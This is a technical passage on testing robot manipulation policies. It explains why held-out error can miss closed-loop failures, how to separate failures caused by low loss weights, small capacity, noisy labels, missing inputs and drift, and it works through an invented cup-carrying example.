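In the last test, someone watches each attempt and records which objective failed first, since later failures may follow from the first one. The label should name an objective, such as "spilled the drink", instead of an output such as rotation. In the WorldToken task, labels like these would show that the button caused 86 of the 87 failures.

Cowling's study of October 2026 shows how much offline errors can miss. It compared four types of robot policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5), each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of the ball-and-basket task. The study did not vary the loss weights, so it is evidence about how to test a controller, not about which weights to use.

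Diffusion Policy, trained on unedited recordings, had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The arm never started to move in 96 percent of its attempts and 47 percent of SmolVLA's, while ACT and π0.5 never had this failure. The held-out error did not reveal the failure, and staying still may even have lowered that error, since many held-out demonstrations began with a short pause in which the correct command was to stay still.

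Separating failures to start from other failures changed the diagnosis. SmolVLA's held-out error correlated weakly with how often the arm started (ρ = −0.18) but strongly with success among the attempts that did start (ρ = −0.81). With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal held-out errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of all attempts and π0.5 in 73 percent. Among attempts that started, the rates were 71 and 73 percent. SmolVLA was therefore about as good as π0.5 once it started, and it failed mainly by not starting.

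Cowling cut the opening pause from the recordings and retrained Diffusion Policy. Successes rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The cut removed frames that, in terms of the earlier audit, had given standing still a large weight. The retrained networks' held-out errors looked slightly worse, though the two sets of held-out frames were not the same. The original Diffusion Policy networks also did better in a brighter room, closer to the conditions of the recordings, where they started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2.

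Among networks of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, held-out error did not predict success. Four SmolVLA networks that differed only in their seed started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts, while their held-out errors differed by about 1 percent. Networks compared across loss weights also share their training data, so small differences in held-out error may not predict how well the robot performs. Each weight setting needs closed-loop tests with more than one seed, and ten attempts per network leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in its success rate.

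Once a closed-loop test has revealed a failure, the designer can often build an offline test for it. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its commands would move the arm within a second.

### Tell the causes apart

The table compares the usual results of these tests for five causes. Errors are on new data unless it says otherwise.

| Cause | Compared with the single-output baseline | After raising the output's weight | After widening the network | Further check |
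|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | Clearly worse | Error falls, often at little cost to other outputs | Little change | Gradient share is low throughout training |
| Small capacity | Clearly worse | Error falls, but another rises clearly | Several errors fall | Widening also weakens the effect of the weights |
| Noisy labels | About equally bad | Little change, though the training error may fall | Little change, or worse | Experts give different commands in the same situation |
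| Missing inputs | About equally bad | Little change | Little change | An extra sensor or earlier frames lower the error |
| Closed-loop drift | About equal, and both look good | Little change offline | Little change offline | Errors grow during a run, and recordings of recoveries help |

A controller can have several of these problems at once. The network may also be too small to learn even one output. The baseline then does as badly as the joint network, as it would with noisy labels. Widening the baseline distinguishes the two causes.

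### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot arm picks up full cups and puts them on a shelf. The network outputs the hand's position, its rotation and how far the gripper is open, and all three written weights are 1. The robot often spills or drops the cups. The first test gives these errors on new recordings.

| Output | Reaching for the cup: joint network, baseline | Holding the cup: joint network, baseline | Tolerance while holding |
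|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 12 mm, 12 mm | 4.0 mm, 3.9 mm | 10 mm |
| Hand rotation | 3.1°, 2.9° | 6.0°, 2.5° | 5° |
| Gripper opening | 0.5 mm, 0.5 mm | 5.0 mm, 4.9 mm | 4 mm |

The rotation and grip errors exceed their tolerances while the robot holds a cup, but only the rotation error is much worse than its baseline, so rotation is the only objective the controller is likely to have given up. In the second test, position accounts for 72 percent of the gradient over all of training, the gripper for 23 percent and rotation for 5 percent. The gradients for rotation and position are almost perpendicular. No other objective strongly opposes rotation, but rotation has little influence on training because its share of the gradient is so small.

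The next table shows the errors after each change, measured while holding a cup and averaged over five seeds. Networks that differ only in their seed vary by about 0.2 on each measure.

| Change | Position | Rotation | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 mm | 6.0° | 5.0 mm |
| Rotation weight raised to 4 | 4.3 mm | 3.0° | 5.1 mm |
| Gripper weight raised to 4 | 4.1 mm | 6.4° | 4.9 mm |
| Network twice as wide | 3.9 mm | 5.7° | 4.9 mm |
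| Training twice as long | 3.9 mm | 5.1° | 5.0 mm |

Raising the rotation weight halves the rotation error and increases the position error by 0.3 mm, which is well within the tolerance. The rotation error on the training data also falls, as expected at a minimum of the weighted loss. Doubling the network's width helps only slightly, so capacity is not the main problem. Training longer helps more, which is consistent with rotation being learned slowly because of its low weight.

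Raising the gripper's loss weight hardly improves the grip and makes rotation worse, so the designer looks at the data. When the demonstrator repeats the same grasp, the recorded gripper openings agree to within 1 mm, which rules out noisy labels. But the fingers hide the cup in the camera images. A network that also receives the force on the fingers has a gripper error of only 2 mm, so a missing input caused the original network's poor grip.

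Finally, the designer runs 100 attempts with the original network and 100 with the higher rotation weight, without the force sensor.

| First objective missed | Original weights | Rotation weight raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup upright | 18 | 3 |
| Keep hold of the cup | 9 | 9 |
| Avoid hitting the shelf | 3 | 3 |
| None (success) | 70 | 85 |

The original controller had given up keeping the cup upright because the effective weight on rotation was low. The designer should keep the higher weight, add the force sensor for the grip, and repeat the closed-loop test with networks trained from other seeds.
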